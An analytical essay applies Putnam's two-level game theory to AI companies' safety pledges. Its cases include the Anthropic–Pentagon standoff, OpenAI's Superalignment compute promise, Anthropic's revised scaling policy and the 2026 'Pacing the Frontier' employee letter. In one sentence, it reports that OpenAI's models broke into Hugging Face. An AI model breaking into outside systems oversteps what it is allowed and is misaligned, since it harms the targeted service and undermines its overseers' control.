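The Pentagon had threatened to end the contract, to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and to use emergency powers to compel it. In Putnam's terms, these threats worsened the company's no-agreement outcome, which should have enlarged its win-set. Losing the contract alone would have mattered little to a company with revenue of about $14 billion a year, but the designation could have driven away customers who also worked for the military. Amodei did not change his position, and on 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and Hegseth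 announced the designation. Anthropic sued in March, and later that month a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation.

Within hours of the deadline, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes, and Altman said the contract also reflected limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon was therefore willing to accept some wording on both subjects, as long as a company did not keep a veto.

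It is harder to tell whether support inside Anthropic made a concession more difficult. In his statement, Amodei argued from principle and from the limits of the technology. He did not warn that his engineers would resign, as a negotiator using Putnam's tactic would have done. Employees did support him publicly, and hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter in favour of the same restrictions. OpenAI's experience suggests what might have happened if he had given way. Its head of robotics resigned over the agreement, and Altman amended the contract within days, admitting that it had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Anthropic had recruited many of its staff on the strength of its safety commitments and might have lost more of them. But some of its investors, according to Reuters, were pressing for a settlement, so a concession would have pleased them.

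Amodei's words to his own side did make compromise harder in one respect. In the hours after Trump's order, he wrote an angry message to employees. It leaked to the press in early March, when the company was talking to the Pentagon again, and he apologised publicly for its tone. Putnam observes that people tolerate some difference between what a leader tells foreigners and what he tells his own supporters, but that depends on the two audiences not reading the same message at the same time.

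Despite the deadlock, the two sides agreed on other subjects. Seven months after ordering agencies to drop Anthropic, Trump signed the White House Accord alongside the company. None of the accord's four layers concerned surveillance or autonomous weapons.

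## Promises that leaders cannot deliver

Anthropic told the Pentagon before the deadline which terms it would refuse. A leader who accepts terms and then does not carry them out is harder to interpret. A rival who might deal with him again needs to know whether the defection was voluntary or involuntary. A sincere leader with reluctant investors needs a pledge they will accept, while deterring an opportunist requires a penalty for breaking his word.

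### Why a leader would offer what his own side refuses

Putnam points out that involuntary defection depends on uncertainty about what the leader's own side will accept. In the worked example, the rival's side insists on a joint pause of at least three months. Suppose the company's leader thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that his investors will accept up to four months, and a 20 per cent chance that they will accept only two. He signs for three months in good faith, and one time in five his investors refuse. If he had known that their limit was two months, he would have told the rival that no deal was possible.

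A dishonest leader may promise something he knows his side will refuse, because the announcement alone brings him good publicity or new recruits. His side does block the pledge, but calling his defection involuntary would be misleading because he expected them to block it.

Putnam's classic case comes from the Kennedy Round, the trade talks of the 1960s. American negotiators agreed to abolish the American Selling Price, a rule under which customs officers valued certain imports, mainly chemicals, at the price of the competing American product. If a foreign dye cost $1 and its American equivalent $2, a 40 per cent duty came to 80 cents instead of 40. In return, European governments offered further cuts in their own chemical tariffs. But Congress did not pass the necessary law, and the exchange fell through. The rest of the trade deal survived because the negotiators had put this exchange in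 a separate agreement. An AI company's leader could similarly put a promise that investors might refuse in a separate agreement from those they will clearly accept.

The mere fear of such a failure can prevent an agreement, even when one side trusts the other's intentions. According to Putnam, one of the main obstacles to economic coordination among Western governments between 1985 and 1987 was German doubt that the Reagan administration could deliver on any promise to cut the US budget deficit.

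Negotiating can still be worthwhile for leaders who are unsure whether their own side will ratify a deal. *When and How Do Domestic Constraints Matter?* (Iida, 1993) found that such negotiators can do better on average than negotiators with no constraints, because the better terms they get when a deal passes can make up for the times it fails.

Three years later Iida published a formal model of involuntary defection. He argued that theorists had neglected failed ratification because they treated each state as a single actor. In his view, incomplete information about what domestic groups want is crucial to explaining why ratification fails. He also found that the terms of an agreement are relatively even when both negotiators face constraints at home.

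A leader who polls his own side beforehand to prevent a failed vote can make one more likely. In Iida's model, such polling can encourage people to vote strategically, and so can the chance to renegotiate after a refusal. Suppose a chief executive asks his staff how long a pause they want. Staff who would accept two months have a reason to say four, because he may then bargain for a longer pause. If they know he can go back to the rival, they also have a reason to reject three months in the hope of something longer.

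### Why outsiders struggle to tell "could not" from "would not"

Outsiders see a leader make a promise and later fail to keep it, but what happens in between usually takes place in private meetings. In 1969 the Japanese prime minister, Eisaku Sato, promised President Nixon limits on textile exports that he then could not deliver. Officials in Washington would have found it hard to tell whether he had tried and failed to persuade his own side or had hardly tried.

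A leader who blames his own side protects his reputation for honesty but damages his reputation for being able to deliver. According to Putnam, Robert Strauss was effective in the Tokyo Round partly because foreign governments had seen that he could win over American interest groups. If a chief executive keeps blaming his investors, rivals will eventually want to talk to the investors instead.

A leader may also say that he would not keep a pledge when in fact he could not. For example, if investors have forced a chief executive to drop a pledge, he may say that he changed his mind, because he would rather look flexible than weak.

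An example with invented numbers shows how credible an excuse for a broken pledge is. Two hundred leaders each make a pledge. Half are sincere, but their own side blocks them 30 per cent of the time. The other half are opportunists, who break their pledges 60 per cent of the time. Everyone who breaks a pledge blames insiders.

| | Sincere | Opportunist |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders who made a pledge | 100 | 100 |
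| Broke it | 30 | 60 |
| Broke it and bore a visible cost | 15 | 6 |
| Broke it and bore no visible cost | 15 | 54 |

Of the 90 leaders who broke a pledge, 30 are sincere, so any one of the 90 has a one in three chance of being sincere. Hearing a leader's excuse does not change this chance, because the opportunists all give the same excuse.

Suppose he has also made a visible sacrifice to try to keep the pledge, such as resigning or giving up a large bonus. Half of the sincere pledge-breakers do so, but only a tenth of the opportunists. Of the leaders who made such a sacrifice, 15 are sincere and 6 are opportunists, so the chance that he is sincere rises to about 71 per cent (15/21). If he has made no visible sacrifice, it falls to about 22 per cent (15/69).

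The sacrifice is informative only as long as opportunists seldom make it. If they learned that it impressed people and began to make it 30 per cent of the time, that row would contain 18 of them instead of 6, and the chance that a leader who had made it was sincere would fall to about 45 per cent. If they made it as often as sincere leaders did, the chance would fall back to one in three. An apology or an angry post about the board is easy to imitate, so it should be treated as weak evidence of sincerity.

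The excuse also becomes less believable when a leader repeats it. If the outcome of each pledge is independent, sincere leaders break two in a row 9 per cent of the time and opportunists 36 per cent. After a leader has broken two pledges and given the same excuse both times, the chance that the leader is sincere is one in five.

### What evidence would separate the two

Real cases don't come with probabilities, but four kinds of evidence bear on whether a leader could have kept his pledge.

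| Evidence | Points to "could not" | Points to "would not" |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | He asked those whose cooperation he needed to accept the pledge | He never put it to them |
| Refusal | A group he could not overrule said no | People who report to him said no, and he let them |
| Gain | Others gained from the failure, and he lost | He gained from making the pledge and again from dropping it |
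| Sacrifice | He gave up money, power or allies to save it | He gave up nothing that outsiders can see |

A refusal is weaker evidence if the leader created the veto himself. OpenAI's Charter pledge to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and help it instead may be an example. thezvi's *OpenAI #16* quotes a *New Yorker* account of OpenAI's investment deal with Microsoft. Amodei, then at OpenAI, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands with this pledge at the top, and Altman agreed to keep it. As the deal was about to close, Amodei found a clause that let Microsoft block any merger. He said that Altman denied the clause existed until a colleague confirmed it. Altman says he doesn't remember this.

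If OpenAI had later tried to merge with such a rival and Microsoft had refused, Altman could have truthfully said that a partner had stopped him, but he would have been responsible for giving Microsoft that power. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reports that the magazine drew on memos by Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, who both went on to found competing companies, so the account should be read with some caution.

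### OpenAI's promise of computing power

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Sutskever, then chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, would lead it. In *Introducing Superalignment*, which also invited researchers to apply for jobs, OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reported that Leike wrote on Twitter that 20 per cent was "not a small amount".

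Ten months later Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received anything close to the promised amount. The company's quarterly budgets gave it a far smaller share, and managers routinely rejected its requests for more in between. A team member gave a similar account in another press report, which OODA Loop summarised. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for computing power.

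The promise was so vague that it was hard to say when OpenAI had broken it. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing capacity by July 2023. The team might have expected 20 units in each of the four years, or 20 units in total, spread evenly at 5 a year. OpenAI could also have reached the 20-unit total by providing 1 unit a year for three years and 17 in the last. On that schedule, the team could have had a single unit in May 2024 without OpenAI having broken its promise.

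Because the promise was tied to the capacity secured "to date", it also shrank relative to OpenAI's total as the company grew. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a brief summary of the *New Yorker* investigation, puts the team's actual share at 1 to 2 per cent of compute. If that means OpenAI's total in 2024, and the total had by then grown fourfold, the team had the equivalent of 4 to 8 per cent of the July 2023 capacity. This would be four times the reported share but still well below the promised 20 per cent.

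OpenAI had also promised the computing power to a research problem, not to a particular team, and wrote that it expected "many teams" to contribute. It could have argued that other groups' work counted towards the total, but it didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment. Disbanding the team makes it less likely that OpenAI had planned to provide most of the computing power in the fourth year, though other teams could have received it.

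If OpenAI did break the promise, the best evidence of why is who refused the requests. According to Kahn's sources, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team it would not get the extra capacity, and others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. Altman was chief executive and could have overruled both. Neither Kahn's sources nor the other accounts describe the board, Microsoft or another investor blocking the allocation, or Altman fighting for it.

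The announcement helped OpenAI recruit researchers and look responsible. Keeping the chips also benefited the company, because other teams could use them to build and run products. The reports mention no visible sacrifice by Altman. After Leike resigned, Altman and Greg Brockman thanked him and described an approach to safety that relied more on testing the models in development than on theories about controlling later ones. They may sincerely have thought this was a better use of resources, but that would mean they had changed their minds without anyone stopping them.

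Kahn's sources disagree mainly about timing. Five said that the shortage worsened after the crisis of November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to win it computing power. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. Both accounts can be true, but they suggest different causes. A shortage from the start would mean that OpenAI never gave the promise much priority, while one that began with Sutskever's departure would mean that the promise had depended on a single sponsor.

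Even the second explanation does not show that Altman was unable to deliver. Nearly the whole staff had just demanded his return, so he was probably in a stronger position to impose an unpopular budget than in July. Their support might not have survived a large transfer of chips away from their own projects, but nobody reports that he tried one.

For Leike, the failure was clearly involuntary. He had recruited people to a team whose resources he did not control, and when he couldn't get those resources, he resigned and publicly criticised the company. A broken promise can therefore be involuntary for the manager who repeated it even when it is voluntary for the executive who could have kept it. The evidence suggests that OpenAI's top leaders could have kept the promise but chose not to. It is not conclusive, because it comes mostly from anonymous members of one side of a budget dispute, and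 internal budgets or messages could show a constraint they did not know about.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter measures for more capable models. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The commitment did not depend on what rivals did.

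Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed it. In the new version, the company lists what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and separately recommends stricter safeguards for the whole industry that it "cannot commit" to alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

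Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, defined as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer has a significant lead |
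| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | To delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

These promises do not cover a close race with at least one careless competitor. Suppose three companies are about to build highly capable models, and two have good safeguards while the third has none. Anthropic has not promised to delay in this case, because it has no clear lead and not every competitor has contained the risk. The short leads that Amodei described in November suggest such cases will be common.

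Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite in its announcement. The first was that it had often been unable to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. The second reason was that US federal policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth. The third was that one company might be unable to achieve the highest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

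The old commitment required Anthropic either to have adequate safeguards or to pause, so this third reason is not a case of "could not", although it sounds like one. If the safeguards were out of reach, the company could still have kept its word by pausing, perhaps for a very long time.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, accepts this in a personal account, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thought the company could not plausibly protect its models against state attackers within about two years unless it paused, potentially for years, or restricted their use so severely that the effect would be similar. He opposed such a slowdown "on the merits" because he thought rivals would not have followed, and a company that stopped before it had convincing evidence of danger might seem to be raising a false alarm. He had pushed for the change for about a year, so the Pentagon's ultimatum,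 delivered on the same day, is unlikely to have caused it.

Karnofsky also expected criticism from people who had thought the policy bound Anthropic in advance. They worry that AI companies will do the wrong thing when it matters, and that flexible rules let managers justify whatever they already want. Karnofsky accepts this concern up to a point, but replies that rigid promises can force a company to spend effort on the wrong problems as the technology changes. He notes that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, including when other developers made no similar commitments, though he accepts that the company was responsible for giving a different impression.

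His reply is stronger about particular safeguards than about the pause. Nobody in 2023 could know which security measures would matter most in 2026, so a detailed list was likely to go out of date. A commitment to stop when safeguards are inadequate doesn't require that kind of prediction, but it does require judging whether stopping alone would help, and he and his critics disagree about that. He thinks a unilateral pause could be right in some future situations but should not be automatic. Critics can answer that a company that waits until then to decide will be deciding when commercial pressure is strongest.

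Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's formal constituencies therefore ratified the removal of the pledge. Neither Anthropic nor Karnofsky reports that anyone asked the board or investors to accept a long pause and was refused. The obstacles they describe are mostly rivals and governments, which belong to Level I, and the limits of the technology, which belong to neither level.

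The company gained the freedom to continue development in a close race. In return it took on new duties, including a public risk report every three to six months and, in certain cases, an outside review. If it justifies going ahead largely by the risks that other developers already create, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report. These duties are much less burdensome than a pause of several years, so they are weak evidence that the leaders made a sacrifice to preserve the original commitment.

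It is also debatable whether Anthropic defected at all. It wrote that the situation in which it would have to pause alone had "not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise before having to keep it. Even so, employees who joined Anthropic because of the commitment, and outsiders who cited it as a model, lost something when Anthropic withdrew it.

The public evidence suggests that the leaders were unwilling rather than unable to keep the pledge. Karnofsky defended the change as his own preference, although it would have been convenient to say that investors had left the company no choice. But the evidence can't rule out that the leaders anticipated a refusal. A chief executive who expects investors to reject a pause of several years may drop the pledge before any of them has to say no, so the records would contain no refusal.

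Some of Karnofsky's remarks fit this possibility. He wanted the greatest reduction in risk "per unit of business pain" and feared that burdensome rules would turn people against safety work in general. He also observed that staff who find a safeguard unreasonable may comply with its wording but ignore its purpose, which is one way for employees to refuse ratification without a vote. But he offers these as reasons to design the policy differently and does not describe any group that had refused.

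There is also some evidence that leaders can deliver on safety pledges. To meet its earlier safety level, Anthropic needed several departments to help prevent its models from assisting users with chemical and biological weapons. Engineers had to build filters into the products, and other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters had blocked. They cooperated, and Karnofsky believes the result would have been worse without the policy. This suggests that staff would carry out a demanding safeguard, but not that investors would have accepted a pause. Board minutes, the trust's advice and correspondence with large investors would be better evidence of whether investors would have accepted one.

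The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, lists four more versions between April and 8 July. A rival who relies on one of the policy's promises has to keep checking that the promise is still there, although the number of revisions does not show that the policy became weaker.

### The White House commitments of 2023

Two cases are too few to show how often AI companies keep their promises. The broadest evidence is in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights from theft and rewarding outsiders who reported flaws.

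The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point only if its own publications up to 31 December 2024 showed that it had met the indicator. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 of them, or about 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53.3 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 76.7 and Microsoft with 73.3, while Apple came last with 13.3. Companies did particularly badly on protecting model weights. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17 per cent in its summary and 22.9 per cent in its results. The difference appears to come from Palantir, which has no points in the summary but all three points in the detailed scores.

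A company can score highly without doing much. The average score for marking AI-generated images and sound was 92.2 per cent, partly because companies that make no such models received the points automatically. Among the eight companies that do make them, the average was 83.9 per cent.

A high score also does not settle doubts about a company's other promises. OpenAI earned the point for advancing safety research but not the one for empowering its trust and safety teams, which only Google and Inflection earned. The researchers excluded press reports, so the complaints about Superalignment could not affect OpenAI's score. The promise of computing power was not one of the White House commitments in any case.

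The study measures what companies disclosed about keeping their commitments, not why they kept or broke them. A company that scored no points for protecting its model weights may have good protections that it keeps secret. It may instead have decided not to pay for them, or its managers may have asked for the money and been refused. Some of the companies hardly develop models, so the commitment may barely have applied to them.

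High scores can also have several causes. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, against 44.6 per cent for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suggest that the commitments were already closer to the early signatories' business practices. If so, these companies may have promised largely what their staff and investors had already accepted, and their scores are weak evidence of whether they could keep a promise that required sacrifices. For instance, every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to sell them.

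The researchers recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they have done about each part of it. This would show outsiders protections that they cannot see now. The report would identify an involuntary defection only if the company also explained who had refused to go along with the commitment, and a chief executive may not want to name the company's own investors.

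## How staff organising and outside pressure change the internal decision

People inside a company may also want a pledge that their leader has not made, and a demand from outside can help them get it. Putnam opens his article with a similar case among governments, the Bonn summit of 1978, where Germany and Japan agreed to stimulate their economies and the United States agreed in return to end its oil price controls. In each government, a powerful minority already wanted, for domestic reasons, what the other governments were demanding.

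In Germany, officials in the Chancellor's Office and the Economics Ministry had argued privately for a stimulus, as had people in the Social Democratic party and the trade unions. The Finance Ministry, the smaller coalition party and the bankers opposed it. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt acted reluctant to the end, and only his closest advisers suspected that he "let himself be pushed" into a policy he privately favoured. In Japan, business groups and the trade ministry used American pressure as an argument against the Ministry of Finance. One finance official attributed the outcome 70 per cent to foreign pressure and 30 per cent to internal politics, while a trade official guessed half and half.

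American negotiators occasionally invited other governments to press the United States harder over its oil imports, because Carter's economic officials wanted a tougher energy policy than his political aides did. Carter's promise at Bonn to raise American oil prices to world levels then became a central argument in the dispute between the two groups. In April 1979 he chose to end price controls gradually, so that prices would reach world levels by October 1981, some months later than he had promised and safely after the next presidential election.

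Putnam concludes that neither the minorities nor the foreign demands would have succeeded alone. He admits it is hard to establish that the minorities needed the demands, since nobody can observe what the governments would have done without a summit.

### Allies, linkage and reverberation

A negotiator may have what Putnam calls silent allies at the other side's table, as the Americans had among German trade unionists, and can also approach them directly. In 1977 the IMF's negotiator feared that Italian unions and left-wing parties would block an austerity programme, so he consulted them and reworked the proposal around long-term investment and recovery, without giving up his short-term demands. The Communists supported the new version at first, but stopped when the party's factions quarrelled. Amodei was looking for allies of this kind when he asked recruits to tell the companies they had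 turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them.

An outside deal can also win votes without changing anyone's opinion. In an invented example, a company has 100 researchers. Thirty would accept a pause even if their company paused alone, 40 would accept one only if rivals paused too, and 30 would reject any pause. A proposal to pause alone would lose 70 to 30, but a proposal to pause with rivals would win by the same margin. This is the synergistic linkage that makes conditional pledges easier to ratify, and Putnam considers it crucial to the Bonn agreement.

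Outside pressure can change people's minds as well, which Putnam calls reverberation. Some people go along because offending outsiders may hurt them later. Others are unsure and follow somebody they trust. One reluctant German official said he came to support the stimulus because even the cautious Bank for International Settlements had done so. If an outside message persuades 25 of the 40 conditional researchers that a pause is worthwhile even without the rivals, a vote to pause alone passes by 55 to 45.

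Reverberation can also work against the outsider. Putnam expects a backlash to be more likely when people see the source of the pressure as an adversary. The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic in February 2026 may be an example, since hundreds of employees of rival companies signed a letter supporting the restrictions the Pentagon wanted removed.

The two mechanisms can be distinguished by their effect on support for a pause by one company. Linkage leaves that support unchanged, at 30 in the example, and increases only the number of people who can get something they want, whereas reverberation increases the support. Employees who ask their own company to pause regardless of what its rivals do have either changed their minds or held that view all along.

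### When a divided organisation can sign more

The earlier example of a computing cap and a research limit is based on a voting example of Putnam's, which also shows how an outsider can change an internal decision. In his version, the flexible 10 per cent prefer agreement B to agreement A.

| Share of members | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 per cent | A | No agreement | B |
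| 45 per cent | B | No agreement | A |
| 10 per cent | B | A | No agreement |

The members would choose B over A by 55 to 45 if the choice were theirs alone. But they would also choose either one over no agreement by the same margin, so outsiders who will sign only A can get it. By contrast, a nearly united organisation, where 90 per cent of members would accept only A, has to refuse outsiders who insist on B.

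The result depends on a simple majority. If ratification takes two-thirds of the votes, the divided organisation cannot sign anything, while the united one can still sign A. Division also doesn't help if each large faction has a veto. If the staff will accept only A and the investors will accept only B, the company can sign neither, however many of its employees are flexible. Factional conflict therefore makes a pledge easier when the factions compete to influence a leader who decides, and harder when each faction can block the decision.

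The example also shows how organising can backfire. If B's supporters make their leader promise beforehand to sign nothing else, he has to turn down A, which a majority would have accepted.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that AI development might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and that society might need the option to buy time. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

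The employees did not ask any company to slow down at that point, propose a speed limit or say who should set one. Gold, in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, described them as urging the government to slow AI development. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, more accurately described their request as asking for that option to exist later.

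In Putnam's terms, the signatories were asking for linkage. They wanted somebody outside their companies to create the option of slowing down together, which no company could create by itself. One Anthropic employee commented under his signature, "We can't do this unless everyone does."

thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, attributes the breadth of support to the wording. The drafters separated preparing to slow down from slowing down, wrote of pacing and not of a pause, and did not spell out the worst dangers. People who disagreed about all of these could therefore sign the same text. They also had outside help. Allwork.Space's *More than 1100 tech workers urge U.S. to back global effort* (2026) reports that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the initiative.

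The signatories disagreed widely in the 70 comments they left on the first day. A member of OpenAI's pretraining staff feared every future he could see without a negotiated slowdown soon. An Anthropic employee did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. A Google researcher thought pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than an improvised one. A member of OpenAI's robotics staff wanted the United States to keep its lead. They all signed a request for tools, but they would probably rank actual pledges very differently, like the members in Putnam's example.

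By the end of the first day 1,134 people had signed, 267 of them anonymously, and a day later the total was 1,224. The many senior signatories included Amodei and several of his co-founders; Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who lead research at OpenAI; Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist; and Anca Dragan, who heads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. thezvi pointed out that employees of Elon Musk's AI company were missing.

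OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. OpenAI said that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future", which did not commit it to anything now. Anthropic pointed to its own research from the previous month. According to Gold, Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond. Endorsing the letter required little of OpenAI and Anthropic, because the signatories had addressed their request to the government.

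The letter may have had more effect on what employees believed about each other. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed to help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. Something is common knowledge when everybody knows it, knows that everybody else knows it, and so on. A researcher who privately favours a slowdown may keep quiet if she thinks her counterparts at rival companies would never accept one. More than a thousand signatures give her reason to think they might, even if nobody has changed their mind. Investors might also reason that a rival would find it harder to hide a forbidden training run if hundreds of its employees had signed.

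### From Coxon's resignation to the listing-day protest

On 4 September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws added to the pressure with a letter calling on all frontier companies to immediately establish a mutually agreed framework for pacing (New York State Assembly, 2026). The lawmakers asked more of the companies than the employees had asked of the government.

Four days later Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, explaining why in a series of posts on X. Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) put their audience at 100 million. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic combined, though the headline counts all three as time at Anthropic. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he had been at Anthropic for only four months.

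Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing towards AI that could improve itself. According to The Free Press Journal's *It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade*, he thought many OpenAI staff had not grasped the stakes. He believed Anthropic's staff understood the danger but felt compelled to race because somebody less careful might otherwise win. He told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but that he feared what it would do as the pressure grew. He was optimistic about coordination because the attack on Hugging Face had made pacing agreements between American companies "more viable".

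Coxon's colleagues had heard much of this before, and one wrote in a group chat that it was "what we've all been saying", according to The Irish Times. Evan Hubinger, who leads work on alignment at Anthropic, stayed at the company and publicly agreed with Coxon. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Hubinger also said Anthropic had no plan yet. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that AI companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone. Coxon, Hubinger, Steele and Kirsch had all signed the July letter, so their statements show people already known to be concerned becoming more outspoken. This is weaker evidence of reverberation than a previously unconcerned person changing their mind would be.

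The demands became stronger. Six employees told the newspaper that some AI workers were now urging executives to pause until proper safeguards existed, a demand that was not in the letter. On 10 September Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments".

On 19 November, the day Anthropic listed its shares, more than 100 people, including Coxon, protested outside its San Francisco headquarters. Nolan reports that they demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement. The table lists these events alongside the actions of the companies' leaders.

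| 2026 | Staff and outsiders | Company leaders |
|---|---|---|
| June | | Anthropic argues that the world lacks tools for pacing AI |
| July | Staff at three companies meet to discuss the Hugging Face attack; the letter appears on the 28th | Altman says pacing may become necessary; OpenAI and Anthropic endorse the letter |
| August | | OpenAI and Anthropic pause some of their training |
| 4 September | State lawmakers call for a pacing framework | |
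| 8 to 11 September | Coxon resigns, others speak out, and Mishkin announces the coalition | In the same week, Altman tells staff that OpenAI would slow down alongside rivals |
| 12 September | | Amodei publishes his first essay on pacing |
| October | | Anthropic's prospectus discloses a delay in pretraining |
| 19 November | Protesters demand a ban on recursive self-improvement | Anthropic lists its shares |
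| 30 November | | Amodei announces the delay and proposes a law |

### What staff pressure can explain

Leaders and staff were reacting to the same events, so a pledge that followed a protest may not have resulted from it. Nolan (2026) writes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the attack on Hugging Face alarmed people inside and outside the companies. Anthropic had already called for pacing tools in June, and Altman told a podcast on the day of the letter that AI companies might have to slow down. The August pauses were mainly a response to particular security failures, which the companies would have had reason to fix even if their staff had said nothing.

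The events of September are better evidence because they came so close together. Altman made his offer to slow down at a staff meeting, in a week when employees were asking for exactly that. Amodei's essay appeared four days after Coxon resigned. But Amodei gave the acceleration of AI and the attack on Hugging Face as his reasons, and he may have started the 3,800-word essay before the resignation. Coxon could well have influenced when it appeared and how much attention it received. He is less likely to have supplied its proposals, which were more detailed than his own.

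Anthropic had already disclosed a delay in its October prospectus, so the November protest cannot have caused the delay that Amodei announced eleven days after it. His proposed speed limit resembles the protesters' demand, but he had named recursive self-improvement as a danger in September, before the protest.

Differences between the companies provide another test. Andrew Trask, whose figures thezvi reproduces, compared the number of signatories with each company's headcount on LinkedIn.

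| Company | Signatories | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8 per cent |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3 per cent |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9 per cent |

Anthropic has the highest share and has made the most commitments, and OpenAI comes second in both. Staff pressure could explain this pattern, but so could cautious leaders attracting cautious staff, or people signing more readily when their chief executive has signed. Three companies are too few to separate these explanations.

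Meta is an exception. Its chief scientist, a vice president of research and at least 60 other employees signed, yet Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown. Senior support was not enough to persuade an unwilling leader who controls the shareholder votes.

Because Amodei signed, he may have been in Schmidt's position. A chief executive who already wants to slow down can tell his investors that his researchers insist on it, and each colleague who signs strengthens his case. The pressure then helps him win ratification but does not change what he wants. Distinguishing this from pressure that changes a leader's aims would require dated drafts of the pledges, or a case where a leader changed the terms after his staff objected.

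Staff can also affect a pledge through other constituencies. After Coxon resigned, senators from both parties called for investigations, and Representative Ro Khanna proposed a new regulatory agency. In the worked example, investors who saw a one-in-ten chance of a harsh law accepted a joint pause of up to five months. If the publicity doubled that chance to one in five, no deal would be worth −5 to them, and their limit would rise to about 5.7 months.

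But publicity can also make agreement harder. Putnam observes that when an issue becomes political, it often draws in people who are less worried about failing to agree, which shrinks the win-set. This is why most professional diplomats value secrecy. A leader could have discussed a 60-day wait with his researchers in private a few months earlier, but protesters who want a ban may treat it as a betrayal.

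### Whether staff favour caution

The letter gives a minimum for how many employees support pacing tools. At Anthropic at least 9.8 per cent did, but the true figure could be anything up to 100 per cent, because employees who did not sign were not voting against the tools. Some may not have seen the letter when Trask counted, and others may have agreed with it but disliked open letters. Signing was also riskier at a company that had not endorsed the letter than at Anthropic, where employees were joining the chief executive, so 62 names at Meta may indicate stronger feelings than 62 at Anthropic.

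Support for tools is weak evidence of support for a pause. The employees who spoke to journalists in September wanted more than was proposed in the letter, but they were a self-selected group of about a dozen across several companies.

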